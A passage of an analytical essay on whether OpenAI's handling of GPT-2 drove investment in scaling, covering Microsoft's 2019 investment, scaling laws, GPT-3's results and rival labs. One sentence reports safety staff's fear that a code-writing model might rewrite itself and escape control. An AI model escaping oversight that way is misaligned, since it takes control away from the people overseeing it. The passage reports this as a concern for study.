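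GPT-3 therefore gave the founders their goal and, it seems, their confidence in scale. They also resented its restricted release. OpenAI let approved users send text to GPT-3 over the internet but kept the weights, and one early member, Shivanshu Purohit, recalls being among the "salty people" still waiting for access. Leahy brought TPUs from his work on GPT-2 and had already learned, painfully, how to train a large model on them. He might have had neither the TPUs nor the experience if OpenAI had published everything in February 2019. But Google was lending TPUs to other amateurs at the time, so the group could probably have found some elsewhere.

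The history is a light-hearted account by people who were by then known for copying GPT-3, and they may have left out older motives. Resentment over GPT-2 alone also does not easily explain Leahy's change of position. In June 2019 he had withheld a weak model to support a norm of caution, but by 2021 he belonged to a group that published strong models on the grounds that outside safety researchers needed them. Phang and colleagues list models of 1.3, 2.7, 6 and 20 billion parameters, most of them the largest public English models of their type when they appeared. The volunteers who built them put a lot of borrowed computing and their own time into the work because they believed size was worth it, and in their history they trace that belief to GPT-3.

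## Microsoft's investment

On 22 July 2019, between the second and third GPT-2 releases, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. That is about 20,000 times what Jeremy Howard thought GPT-2 had cost to train. If withholding the model helped persuade anyone with a large budget of the investment claim, Microsoft is the first candidate to examine.

Besides funding bigger language models, Microsoft's $1 billion bought it the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and an effective veto over major decisions, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology site that went through more than 200 court documents. Kahn (2019) pointed out the week of the investment, in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, that some of the money would probably return to Microsoft as payment for computing. Amy Hood,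 Microsoft's chief financial officer, expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more by selling it computing than from its capped share of the profits. The $1 billion figure therefore exaggerates how much Microsoft was betting on scale.

Most of the evidence about Microsoft's reasons for investing comes from two court cases unrelated to GPT-2. One was the American government's antitrust case against Google. In the other, Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit mission and Microsoft of helping. A jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case had already made years of Microsoft's emails public.

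### Talks before GPT-2

Microsoft began supplying OpenAI with discounted computing in 2016, partly for publicity. An internal slide deck from that August listed a "halo effect" for Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, among the benefits. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, confirmed at the trial that the company had expected the discounts to help its marketing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*.

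In 2017 OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers from Microsoft to train a system that could beat the best players of the video game Dota 2. Sam Altman, who later became OpenAI's chief executive, told Nadella it would be the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, thought that Altman's and Musk's fame would help Azure, but that the deal would cost too much. OpenAI took the project to Google.

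Microsoft's executives were still unimpressed in January 2018. In an email quoted in Khaleej Times' *Microsoft boss to testify on his role in OpenAI's founding* (2026), Nadella wrote that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it might help Microsoft. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited the laboratory and seen no immediate breakthrough. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (the graphics chips used for training).

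Scott worried that OpenAI would leave for Amazon and disparage Microsoft. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* treats keeping OpenAI away from Amazon as the main attraction at this stage. Scott also saw OpenAI quickly gaining credibility among AI researchers, but he doubted that its goodwill alone was worth the price. OpenAI's computing bills were rising too. Nadella testified that by 2018 Microsoft was no longer comfortable treating them as a marketing expense, according to Oninvest's *New details of the trial against OpenAI*.

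A year before GPT-2, Microsoft had considered paying for OpenAI's fame and largely decided against it. The same people are therefore less likely to have thought that more fame in February 2019 was worth a billion dollars.

Microsoft also knew about OpenAI's commercial plans before newspapers covered GPT-2. Later in 2018, Scott had dinner with Altman and learned that OpenAI was raising $500 million through a new company with a cap on investors' profits, and that one of the investors was Reid Hoffman, a member of Microsoft's board. Scott testified that Microsoft still had a great deal of technical, financial and legal checking to do before committing itself, GeekWire reports.

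### The demonstration for Bill Gates

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February and its new profit-making company in March. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), Nadella, Scott and other Microsoft executives already favoured an initial investment by the spring, but Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder and still a member of its board, was holding out.

In Hao's account, neither Dota 2 nor OpenAI's work with a robot hand excited Gates. He wanted a system that could help with research by digesting books, grasping scientific ideas and answering questions about what it had read. GPT-2 was a long way from that, but it could produce basic summaries and answer some questions. Some of OpenAI's researchers wondered whether a larger version, trained on more text and on tasks closer to what Gates had in mind, might at least make him neutral. In April a small group of them flew to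 Seattle and showed him an enlarged GPT-2. Hao writes that the demonstration won him over just enough for the deal to go through.

Nadella remembers Gates as less persuaded. He testified that he and Scott had driven the decision, and that Gates clearly wanted Microsoft to build its own AI instead of making such a large bet on OpenAI. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) covers a 2025 interview in which Nadella recalled Gates telling him, "Yeah, you're going to burn this billion dollars". Nadella needed the board's approval, but he said it had not been hard to convince people that the area mattered.

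These accounts can both be true. Gates may have made the remark before April, or he may have still thought the investment unwise after he stopped opposing it. Each account also flatters the people at its centre. OpenAI's researchers had reason to think their trip mattered, and Nadella looks bolder if he overruled Microsoft's founder. In both accounts, Gates at most stopped opposing the investment.

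Gates didn't leave the demonstration convinced about scale. On 18 July, four days before Microsoft announced the deal, GeekWire reported his view that AI's biggest impact might be decades away. Years later, over dinner with OpenAI's leaders, he still doubted that large language models could work, according to a news article excerpted by Digital Scholarship. He said he would stay sceptical until one could do something requiring critical thinking, such as passing an advanced school biology test. Five months after that dinner, GPT-4 astonished him by answering 59 of 60 questions correctly.

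The April demonstration was also poor evidence about the effect of size in particular. If the researchers followed their plan, they changed the model's size, training text and tasks all at once. Gates could have seen that the new system did more of what he wanted, but not which change was responsible.

The demonstration also did not depend on OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. When the researchers went to Seattle, the public could download only the smallest version, so Gates saw something that almost nobody outside OpenAI had seen. But the researchers had enlarged the model for him, and they could have done that even if OpenAI had released the original in February.

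*The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports that Altman also flew to Seattle several times to show Nadella OpenAI's models privately. Nadella and his colleagues could therefore judge the work for themselves much better than newspaper readers could, and had less need to infer its value from OpenAI's alarm.

### Kevin Scott's email

The best contemporary evidence of Microsoft's reasons is an email that Scott sent to Nadella and Gates early on 12 June 2019, two months after the demonstration. Fortune (2024) reported that it became public through the Google antitrust case. The exhibit, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), is four pages long, but most of the second page and all of the last two are redacted in the court version.

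Scott began the readable part by saying he found it interesting that the ambition of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain (Google's other main AI group) was driving the design of everything from chips and networks to programming tools. He had been highly dismissive of the laboratories when they were competing over what he called game-playing stunts, and he admitted that this was a mistake. He began to take them seriously when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily replicate. When he looked into how far Microsoft was behind Google in training models, he became "very, very worried".

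The only model Scott named was Google's BERT-large. Microsoft had the template for it but took about six months to train its own copy because its infrastructure was inadequate. Scott estimated that Google had gained a year to put BERT into its products and move on to larger models. One measure of how well Google Search answered questions had just risen by ten percentage points because of BERT-like models, and Gmail's autocomplete was getting "scarily good". Scott concluded that Microsoft was several years behind its competitors in the scale of its machine learning.

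BERT-large has 340 million parameters, less than a quarter as many as the full GPT-2. Connor Leahy announced his flawed full-size copy of GPT-2 six days before Scott's email. It had taken about a week to train on Google's chips, which helps explain why Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was worried about infrastructure.

Nadella replied to Scott's email the same day, copying in Hood, and called it a very good email explaining "why I want us to do this". He evidently wanted the deal already.

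The readable text does not mention GPT-2. Scott may have had it in mind when he mentioned models that Microsoft couldn't easily replicate, because he had just named OpenAI, and GPT-2's missing weights and training code made it harder to copy. But his example was a model whose design Google had published, so a model did not have to be secret to alarm him.

The email was about OpenAI, so the redacted passages presumably contained more about the company. Because the antitrust case was about Google, readers of the visible passages may overestimate how much Google mattered in Scott's thinking.

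A document from the Musk case makes this less of a worry. It is a confidential memo, described by GeekWire, in which Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board in June 2019 to approve the investment. In it, too, Scott warned that Google had used its own training infrastructure to pull ahead and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" its results. He told the board that Microsoft lacked the experience and talent to build its own programme without a lot of time and risk. He also wanted a "frontier AI workload" for Azure, meaning a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what computing infrastructure to build, as Google's own laboratories already did for Google.

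This is an argument for spending heavily on scale, but it only partly matches the investment claim. Scott evidently expected larger models to be worth having. However, neither the email's readable text nor GeekWire's account of the memo contains a forecast of how much better a model ten or a hundred times larger would be. A company can also match a rival's spending simply because it fears falling behind, and Microsoft would have learned to build large computing clusters even if OpenAI's next model had disappointed.

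### Google, GPT-2 and the publicity

Fear of Google explains why Microsoft wanted to do more large-scale AI, but not why it chose OpenAI. Gates also wanted Microsoft to catch up, but he thought it should do the work itself. Scott argued that OpenAI had people and experience that Microsoft lacked. In his deposition, Nadella added that he and Scott had found OpenAI's work on transformers and large language models, the GPT series, more promising than the alternatives.

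If his memory is right, GPT-2 probably mattered a good deal, because in the spring of 2019 it was OpenAI's best evidence that this line of research worked. But he was testifying after ChatGPT had made the choice look good, and people tend to remember having backed ideas that later succeeded. In 2025 he described the investment more modestly, saying that Microsoft had a fairly high tolerance for risk and that he had not expected a hundredfold return.

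The argument that publicity motivated the investment rests mainly on Microsoft's concern for its image. In Kahn's 2023 account, Nadella was desperate to show that Microsoft, which was seen as trailing in AI, could work at the field's leading edge, and OpenAI was good at the splashy demonstrations he wanted. GPT-2 was the most recent of these, and the February coverage had made it famous. OpenAI's caution may also have helped, since Nadella stressed safety when he announced the deal. But Microsoft could want to be associated with a famous laboratory without holding any belief about larger models, and it had known since 2016 that OpenAI was good at publicity.

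The press does not seem to have connected the deal with the withholding either. Jeremy Kahn had written about GPT-2 and fake news in February. His July article on the investment listed Dota 2, the robot hand and a program that continued a piece of text convincingly among OpenAI's achievements, but did not mention that OpenAI had held that program back. He did report that OpenAI suspected the way to general intelligence was to keep increasing the data in its experiments, which would need ever more servers. That is close to the strong claim, and more than he had told readers about scale in February. GeekWire's headline on 22 July quoted a promise to build a computing platform of "unprecedented scale". The investment may therefore have advertised scale to other companies more directly than the warning about GPT-2 had.

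Evidence that the February publicity influenced Microsoft would most likely date from the weeks between the announcement and the April demonstration. It might be a message in which an executive forwarded the announcement, or a news story about it, and suggested another look at OpenAI. It might also be a request from Gates or Scott to see GPT-2 because of what they had read, or a board paper that listed OpenAI's new fame, or its reputation for caution, among the reasons to invest. A sudden change in the pace of the talks after 14 February would be weaker evidence, because the model's results came out the same day and could also have caused it.

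None of this appears in the readable parts of Scott's email, in Hao's account of the demonstration, or in GeekWire's reports on the exhibits and testimony. That does not settle the question, because Musk's lawyers chose their exhibits to show that OpenAI had betrayed a charity, and had little reason to include an email about a news story. Between Scott's dinner with Altman in 2018 and April 2019, Microsoft's leaders went from doubt to wanting a deal, and the published documents do not show exactly when or why. OpenAI announced GPT-2 during those months. It could have helped change their minds through its results, its publicity or both, but the reasons Scott gave in June were Google's lead and a model that Google had published openly.

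## Scaling laws and GPT-3

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, is more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2. OpenAI trained it on part of a computing cluster that Microsoft had supplied. Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives an estimate of around $5 million for the training, about a hundred times what Jeremy Howard thought GPT-2 had cost. The investment claim is an argument for exactly this kind of spending, so OpenAI's reasons for building GPT-3 are good evidence of how belief in scale led to spending.

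### From a warning to a larger model

OpenAI's interest in larger language models came partly from safety research. According to Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, one of Dario Amodei's teams began training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour in 2017, starting with a simulated figure that learned to do backflips. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for people to discuss human values with it, but the first GPT was too limited for that. He began working with Alec Radford, and he and other safety researchers trained the series of larger models that ended with GPT-2.

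Many people at OpenAI had doubted that training on language alone would lead very far. Hao writes that GPT-2 made them reconsider, because learning to predict the next word better had also improved the model at tasks that seemed only loosely related. Meanwhile, OpenAI's robotics team kept having trouble with its robot hand's hardware. Amodei came to see larger language models as perhaps the fastest route to general intelligence, though probably not the only thing needed, which is a cautious version of the strong claim. These people had access to the full GPT-2, so OpenAI's decision to withhold it from everyone else cannot be what persuaded them.

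The warning about GPT-2 created a problem for anyone who wanted a bigger model. If GPT-2 was dangerous enough to withhold, its successor would presumably be more dangerous. In Hao's account, Amodei nevertheless concluded that OpenAI should scale its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, and Sam Altman agreed.

Remmelt Ellen, a critic of this reasoning who has supported new researchers through the AI Safety Camp programme, reconstructs it as follows. Amodei thought that a laboratory with a lead could use the time to make its model safe before releasing it. If OpenAI held back, more reckless competitors would get there first and release at once. The argument favours big jumps because they give a longer lead. OpenAI had already enlarged GPT-2 modestly for its demonstration to Bill Gates. Microsoft was about to deliver a machine with 10,000 of the most powerful training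 chips then available, and Amodei wanted to use all of them at once.

Many of Amodei's colleagues doubted this would work. At the time, researchers called a model large if it took a few dozen chips to train, and doctoral students at the best American universities felt lucky to have ten. Some at OpenAI argued for growing the model gradually, which they thought would be more scientific and predictable. The other leaders sided with Amodei, for reasons that had little to do with misuse. Ilya Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling transformers, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible.

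Amodei's argument depended on OpenAI being willing to withhold a model, because publishing a larger one would have spread the danger sooner. OpenAI had just shown that willingness with GPT-2, which may have made it easier for worried staff to support a much larger model. If so, the decision to withhold GPT-2 contributed to spending on scale more directly than any headline did. This is an inference, since Hao does not report anyone at OpenAI citing GPT-2 as a precedent. GPT-3 might also have gone ahead anyway, because Sutskever, Brockman and Altman were in favour.

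### A formula for the returns to size

While OpenAI was training GPT-2, another of Amodei's teams was starting to measure how much scale helps. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published the results that January. Their formulas predict a model's loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, so lower is better. When a model has enough data and trains for long enough, its loss depends on its size in this way:

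L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³

N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary and the positions of words. This is a power law, which means that multiplying the size by some factor always multiplies the loss by the same amount, wherever one starts. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. Going from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion gives

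L(175 billion) / L(1.5 billion) = (1.5 / 175)^0.076 ≈ 0.70

so the formula predicts a loss 30% lower, provided that data is not the limit. This sounds modest for a model 117 times larger, but loss is a logarithm. On the web text that Kaplan and colleagues used, the formula gives losses of about 2.30 and 1.60, which correspond to perplexities of 10 and 5.

The formula can also discourage an investor, because halving the loss through size alone would take a model about 9,000 times larger. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that a power law means diminishing returns, and the textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that such a law is a local fit to experiments, not a universal theorem. But a laboratory could use the formula to forecast roughly how much lower its loss would be before it spent anything, which it could not do with GPT-2's results.

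Kaplan and colleagues also had much broader evidence than GPT-2's four models. They trained models from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion, a factor of about two million, and saw no sign of the trend changing at the largest sizes. They also found that a model's shape had little effect on its loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a network with 48 narrower layers, like GPT-2's. A laboratory could therefore improve a model mostly by making it bigger. For ten times the computing budget, they recommended about five times the parameters and only twice the data. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper shifted this balance towards data in 2022.

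The largest model tested in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" was no bigger than GPT-2, so a forecast for 175 billion parameters was an extrapolation of more than a hundredfold. The paper also estimated where its own formulas had to fail. Under its recommendations, data grows so slowly that the predicted loss eventually falls below what that much data could support. This would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computation (one is a quadrillion operations a second for a day) and a trillion parameters, though either figure could be wrong by a factor of ten. OpenAI's $5 million training run for GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which was not very far from where the company's own researchers expected the trend to break down.

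*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says Kaplan's advice to favour size led to models such as GPT-3. The research could plausibly have had that effect, since people at OpenAI knew about it long before it was published in January 2020. But the published paper could only have influenced people elsewhere, because Amodei was already arguing for the largest possible model before Microsoft's machine had arrived.

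### What GPT-3 showed

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, describe GPT-3 as the largest of eight models, the smallest of which has 125 million parameters. They kept GPT-2's design almost unchanged and trained all eight on the same amount of text, so comparing the models nearly isolates the effect of size. When they extended the power-law trend to a hundred times more computation, they saw "only a slight (if any) departure" from it.

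Gwern's numbers, put in the same units, show that loss fell from 2.30 for GPT-2 to 1.73 for GPT-3, or by about a quarter. He estimated that it had halved, but he seems to have compared a figure in bits with one in natural logarithms. The fall is a little smaller than the 30% the formula predicts, as expected, because the formula assumes that training continues until the model stops improving, and OpenAI stopped earlier. GPT-3's perplexity was close to half of GPT-2's. Both comparisons are rough because the two models were tested on different texts.

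Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 zero-shot and "few-shot", typically with 10 to 100 worked examples in the prompt. They did not adjust the model's parameters in either case.

| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 63.2% | 76.2% | 86.4% |
| Reading comprehension, on which people score about 89 | 55 | 81.5 | 85.0 |
| Factual questions | 4.1% | 14.6% | 29.9% |

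LAMBADA shows how hard such gains are to interpret. GPT-3 is nearly seven doublings larger than GPT-2. Its zero-shot accuracy rose about two points per doubling from GPT-2's filtered score, or a little over three from the unfiltered one, and some of that gain came from more and different training text. Someone who looked only at zero-shot accuracy could have said the returns were still shrinking. The worked examples added another ten points. They had lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20%, so the ability to benefit from them came with size.

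Before GPT-3, other researchers had pointed out that the second of two recent record-holding models was twice the size of the first but only 1.5 points more accurate on LAMBADA. They concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". Brown and colleagues quote this and reply that the path still looks promising. In 2020, specialists still openly disagreed about whether scaling up was worth the investment, long after most of them had accepted that larger models do better.

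GPT-3's most striking result was in arithmetic. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, could add or subtract two-digit numbers correctly about half the time. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, and 80% of three-digit ones. It had probably not memorised the answers, since a search of its training text found only 17 of 2,000 three-digit additions. Nobody could have predicted this jump from the smooth fall in loss, and Kaplan and colleagues had warned that steady improvement in loss might hide sudden changes in ability. A laboratory could now predict how far a larger model's loss would fall but not what the model would be able to do, and for an optimist that uncertainty was a reason to keep scaling up.

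Making the models larger did not help with every task. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and none of the eight models could spell words backwards. Brown and colleagues also found that a bug had left some test questions in the training text. They could not afford to train the model again, but they checked the overlap and thought it had little effect on most results.

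"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also tested OpenAI's old worry about fake news. About 80 Americans per model judged whether short news articles were written by a person or a machine, and this time nobody hand-picked the samples. Readers were right 76% of the time about the smallest model's articles, 62% at 1.3 billion parameters, 55% at 13 billion and 52% for GPT-3, which is hardly better than guessing. The decline was uneven, as the 350-million-parameter model fooled more people than the next larger one. In November 2019, OpenAI had reported that readers found the full GPT-2 barely more credible than a model half its size. The GPT-3 results suggest that this was a pause or a feature of that test, and that text kept getting more convincing with scale.

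### From a paper to a product

The results convinced few people at first. Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that most readers in May 2020 thought it absurd to train a model over a hundred times larger for moderate gains on tests. But he now expected the gains to continue, and thought a model with trillions of parameters would cost perhaps $10 million to $100 million.

Opinion changed after June, when OpenAI opened its commercial interface to GPT-3 and approved users could try the model themselves. By Gwern's account, researchers were saying within half a year that the result had been obvious. He is partisan, but other evidence fits his account. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop report, says that participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities had come merely from scaling the model and its data,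 and that several expected the trend to continue in much larger models. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) told a wider audience that GPT-3's ability to pick up tasks from a few examples had been mostly absent in GPT-2, and showed that average accuracy on 42 tests rose with model size.

Others used the same model and accepted only the modest claim. The post *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* predicts that people will make wonderful things with larger models, but that the models will not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not.

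The interface also undid Amodei's plan to scale first and release later. OpenAI's lead was supposed to give it time for safety work, but the company used that lead to sell access to the model. SuperSummary's study guide to Hao's *Empire of AI* says that OpenAI's safety staff worried most about GPT-3's ability to write code, which they feared might one day let a program rewrite itself and escape control. OpenAI still released the interface within weeks of publishing the paper. Hao reports that Amodei and others later complained to board members that Altman had treated the decision as settled while letting dissenters believe they had a say.

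### What rivals did

Hao gives the fullest account of how other companies responded to GPT-3. Researchers at Google were shocked that OpenAI had beaten them with the transformer, which Google had invented. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's research division, urged his staff to pool their computing power and train one giant model. Google's leaders did not take up the idea until after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, when it seemed to threaten Google's business.

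Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, asked for resources to build large language models. Their leaders refused, and the researchers gathered computing power on their own initiative. Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, did not believe that scaling alone would bring real scientific progress. In China, Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu became more interested in large models but treated them as one line of research among several. ChatGPT changed the plans of all these companies because it was evidence that large models could make money.

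Geoffrey Irving, who had led research in OpenAI's safety group, joined DeepMind in October 2019, between the releases of the third and fourth GPT-2 models. He soon circulated a memo he had brought with him, which argued that training on language alone could lead to general intelligence and made the case for the benefits of scaling up language models. Belief in scale therefore spread between the laboratories during the staged release, but through an insider who had seen OpenAI's research and did not need a press campaign to learn what OpenAI thought of larger models. Even after the memo, according to Hao, it took GPT-3 to convince DeepMind to give this work more resources.

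*The Scaling Hypothesis* helps explain why rivals were slow to match GPT-3. Gwern wrote that Google and DeepMind had the chips, money and people to build their own GPT-3 but did not believe in scale. He thought Google's researchers were too practical for such an expensive gamble, while OpenAI was acting like a start-up that bets on a truth nobody else accepts. Three months after GPT-3, he challenged readers to name one new model of the ordinary kind with even 17 billion parameters, the size of the previous record-holder. He doubted that an arms race would follow. If he was right about his rivals' attitude, OpenAI could publish its best evidence for scale in January 2020 without helping them much, because the people best placed to use it did not believe it.

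Hao probably draws too sharp a line at ChatGPT, however. When Gwern returned to the subject in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT, several organisations had built their own equivalents of GPT-3 and Facebook was releasing one publicly. DeepMind and Google Brain were prioritising scaling, and Google's PaLM was so large that Gwern expected no ordinary transformer to exceed it. Rivals had therefore begun to act on the investment claim while their chief executives were still holding back. ChatGPT led companies to spend more and made them more willing to release products. Gwern compared it to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 startled the United States into a space race. He had predicted that the big companies would be too frightened of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly, and he later called this his most important mistake.

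Hao attributes the changes at these companies to GPT-3 and ChatGPT, not to the warning about GPT-2. Any effect of withholding GPT-2 should have been clearest between February 2019 and mid-2020, but the only change she describes at a rival in that period is Irving's memo.

### The charge against safety researchers

Ellen accuses Amodei and his collaborators of speeding up the whole field while claiming to make it safer. He focuses on people who went on to found, lead or advise Anthropic, and acknowledges that he is arguing one side. They trained GPT-2 and GPT-3, enlarging the model more than a thousandfold in a few years, and helped to invent the method of training on human judgements that later made such models commercially viable. They also published their work. Ellen does not regard the scaling-laws paper as dangerous information, but he thinks it drew competitors' attention to scaling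 sooner. He also asks why anyone who wanted to avoid a race would show competitors how to join it by publishing the GPT-3 paper.

His point about the scaling laws is close to what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, though he understates what the paper contained. Although the idea that scale helps was old, the exponents, the advice on dividing up a compute budget and the finding that a model's shape hardly matters were new, and useful to anyone planning a large model.

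People usually reply that somebody else would have done the same. Ellen says that Amodei's team believed this, and there is some evidence for it. Kaplan and colleagues mention that, just after they finished their work, another group published similar predictions about model size and data. Brown and colleagues list language models of 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters that appeared between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Even without GPT-3, the record for model size therefore grew about elevenfold in little more than a year. If that pace had continued, someone would have reached 175 billion parameters in 2021.

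Hao's reporting is evidence against the reply. She concludes that before ChatGPT no other company, even in Silicon Valley, was willing to spend unlimited sums on scaling, and that it took OpenAI's unusual mixture of rich founders, ideology and Altman's talent for raising money. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China could have got a billion dollars for a technology without explaining exactly what it would be and what it was good for. Google is harder for defenders of the reply to explain, because it had everything it needed and its leaders still rejected Dean's plan after seeing GPT-3 work.

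Both sides can be partly right. Judging by the models Google and others had built by early 2022, someone would probably have scaled without OpenAI. But those companies had GPT-3 to learn from, so we can't tell from their models when they would have started on their own. Without OpenAI, a model like GPT-3 seems more likely to have arrived some years late than on time or never. Ellen guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, but he offers no calculation, and nobody has a good way to check his guess.

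Paul Christiano, who worked with Amodei at OpenAI, was among those who gave a different defence, which accepts that scaling sped up progress. It holds that if developers go slowly while chips keep improving, somebody can later use the accumulated hardware to make a sudden, more disruptive leap. Looking back, Christiano thought this effect was real and probably mattered more than the extra safety work that slower progress would have allowed. Ellen answers that buying chips also leads manufacturers to make more of them, and that a company racing recklessly could use the same excuse. His first objection is stronger, since Microsoft was building data centres partly because OpenAI wanted to fill them.

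Little of Ellen's charge concerns withholding. He mentions that OpenAI took about nine months to release GPT-2, but he complains that its published methods let Connor Leahy attempt a copy in the meantime. He would have preferred that OpenAI publish less or, better still, refuse to build GPT-2's successors. Withholding is relevant to his charge mainly because of Amodei's plan, in which the promise to release later became a reason to scale now. That promise may have eased some consciences inside OpenAI, but Ellen blames the papers and the working model for alerting everyone else. A laboratory that had published all of GPT-2 in February 2019 and then built and sold GPT-3 would face nearly the same accusation.

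## Other models, released with and without warnings

Between October 2018 and February 2020, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft announced five large language models without the kind of warning OpenAI attached to GPT-2. Four of the five were larger than GPT-2. If people came to believe that bigger models work better because of the alarm over GPT-2, these five announcements should have done less to spread that belief.

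| Model | Announced | Parameters | What outsiders got | Danger announced | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (Google) | October 2018 | 110 and 340 million | Code and weights | No | Researchers built many other models on it |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | The smallest version at first, all four sizes by November | Yes, prominently | General press, with most headlines about withholding or misuse |
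| Megatron-LM (Nvidia) | August 2019 | 8.3 billion | Training code and the weights of a smaller model | No | Trade press, with headlines about size and speed |
| T5 (Google) | October 2019 | Up to 11 billion | Code, training text and weights | No | Chiefly specialists |
| Meena (Google) | January 2020 | 2.6 billion | A paper | Safety and bias, in one closing paragraph | General and trade press, with headlines about quality |
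| Turing-NLG (Microsoft) | February 2020 | 17 billion | A private demonstration for a few academics | No | Trade press, with most headlines about size |

Citation counts don't measure how much each of these models influenced beliefs about scale, because researchers cite BERT when they use it, whatever they think of its size.

### Open models that researchers adopted

Google published BERT four months before OpenAI announced GPT-2. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of size by training versions with different numbers of layers. Accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another was 77.9% with three layers, 81.9% with six and 84.4% with twelve. The largest version, with 24 wider layers, reached 86.6%. Larger models did better on every task in the comparison, including one with only 3,600 labelled examples.

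Devlin and colleagues wrote that it had "long been known" that larger models keep improving at translation and language modelling. They claimed only to be the first to show convincingly that "extreme" model sizes, by which they meant 340 million parameters, also help on tasks with little training data. The claim that larger models keep improving was therefore in print, as something specialists already knew, before OpenAI withheld any version of GPT-2.

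Google released BERT with no mention of danger. Devlin and Chang (2018) wrote in *Open Sourcing BERT* on 2 November that anyone in the world could train a leading question-answering system in about 30 minutes on one of Google's cloud chips. The following August, VentureBeat's *Nvidia trains world's largest Transformer-based language model* listed models from Microsoft, Google, Baidu and Facebook that built on BERT. Towards Data Science published an article titled *2019: The Year of BERT*.

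People who downloaded BERT could run both sizes on their own task and see how much the extra parameters helped. Nobody outside OpenAI and its partners could do that with the full GPT-2 until November 2019. BERT, released openly and without a warning, evidently also helped persuade people with large budgets to take size seriously. Nvidia, announcing its own large model, pointed out that the bigger BERT scored about 3% higher on average than the smaller one on a standard set of language tests. BERT-large was also the only model that Kevin Scott named in the readable part of his worried email to Microsoft's leaders.

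But BERT's release cannot show what would have happened if OpenAI had released GPT-2 the same way, because BERT does not write fluent text. It learns by filling gaps in text, which suits it to classifying sentences or finding an answer in a document. Google therefore had no sample like GPT-2's unicorn story to show reporters, and people had little reason to fear that BERT would be used to mass-produce fake news. Companies also adopted BERT because it improved products such as search, which GPT-2 did not do in 2019.

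BERT's popularity did not settle the investment claim either. The article in Towards Data Science cites GPT-2 and Nvidia's model as proof that enlarging a language model improves it, then reports evidence of diminishing returns. It compares this to the limit computer vision researchers reached when they kept adding layers to their networks. Other researchers had shrunk models without losing much accuracy, which suggested that developers could improve models considerably without making them larger.

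*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the Google paper that introduced T5, made a more systematic case for scale. It compared many ways of building and training a model that takes in text and produces text. Most of the training tasks in which a model repairs damaged text worked about equally well. The overall design mattered more, and the original transformer layout did best. Google's researchers then combined the choices that had worked and trained models of up to 11 billion parameters, which set records on many tests.

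Google's work on T5 partly answers Hugh Zhang's doubt about GPT-2, that a better design might have achieved as much with fewer parameters. Google had looked for better designs first and still found that size added a lot. It published the weights of a model seven times as large as GPT-2, with no warning, and the paper came out shortly before OpenAI released the full GPT-2. T5 was closer to GPT-2 than BERT was, because it produces text, but Google trained it to fill gaps and perform set tasks, and did not present it as a tool for writing essays.

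GPT-2 also has a small part in Google's own account of this research. In *Exploring Transfer Learning with T5*, Roberts and Raffel (2020) write that training a model on unlabelled text and then adapting it first succeeded in 2018, and they credit the first GPT, BERT and two other systems from that year. T5 still came after GPT-2, so its makers knew about GPT-2 when they were deciding how large a model to train. But they had also seen BERT succeed at Google, which is enough to explain why they would want a bigger model.

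### A larger model without a warning

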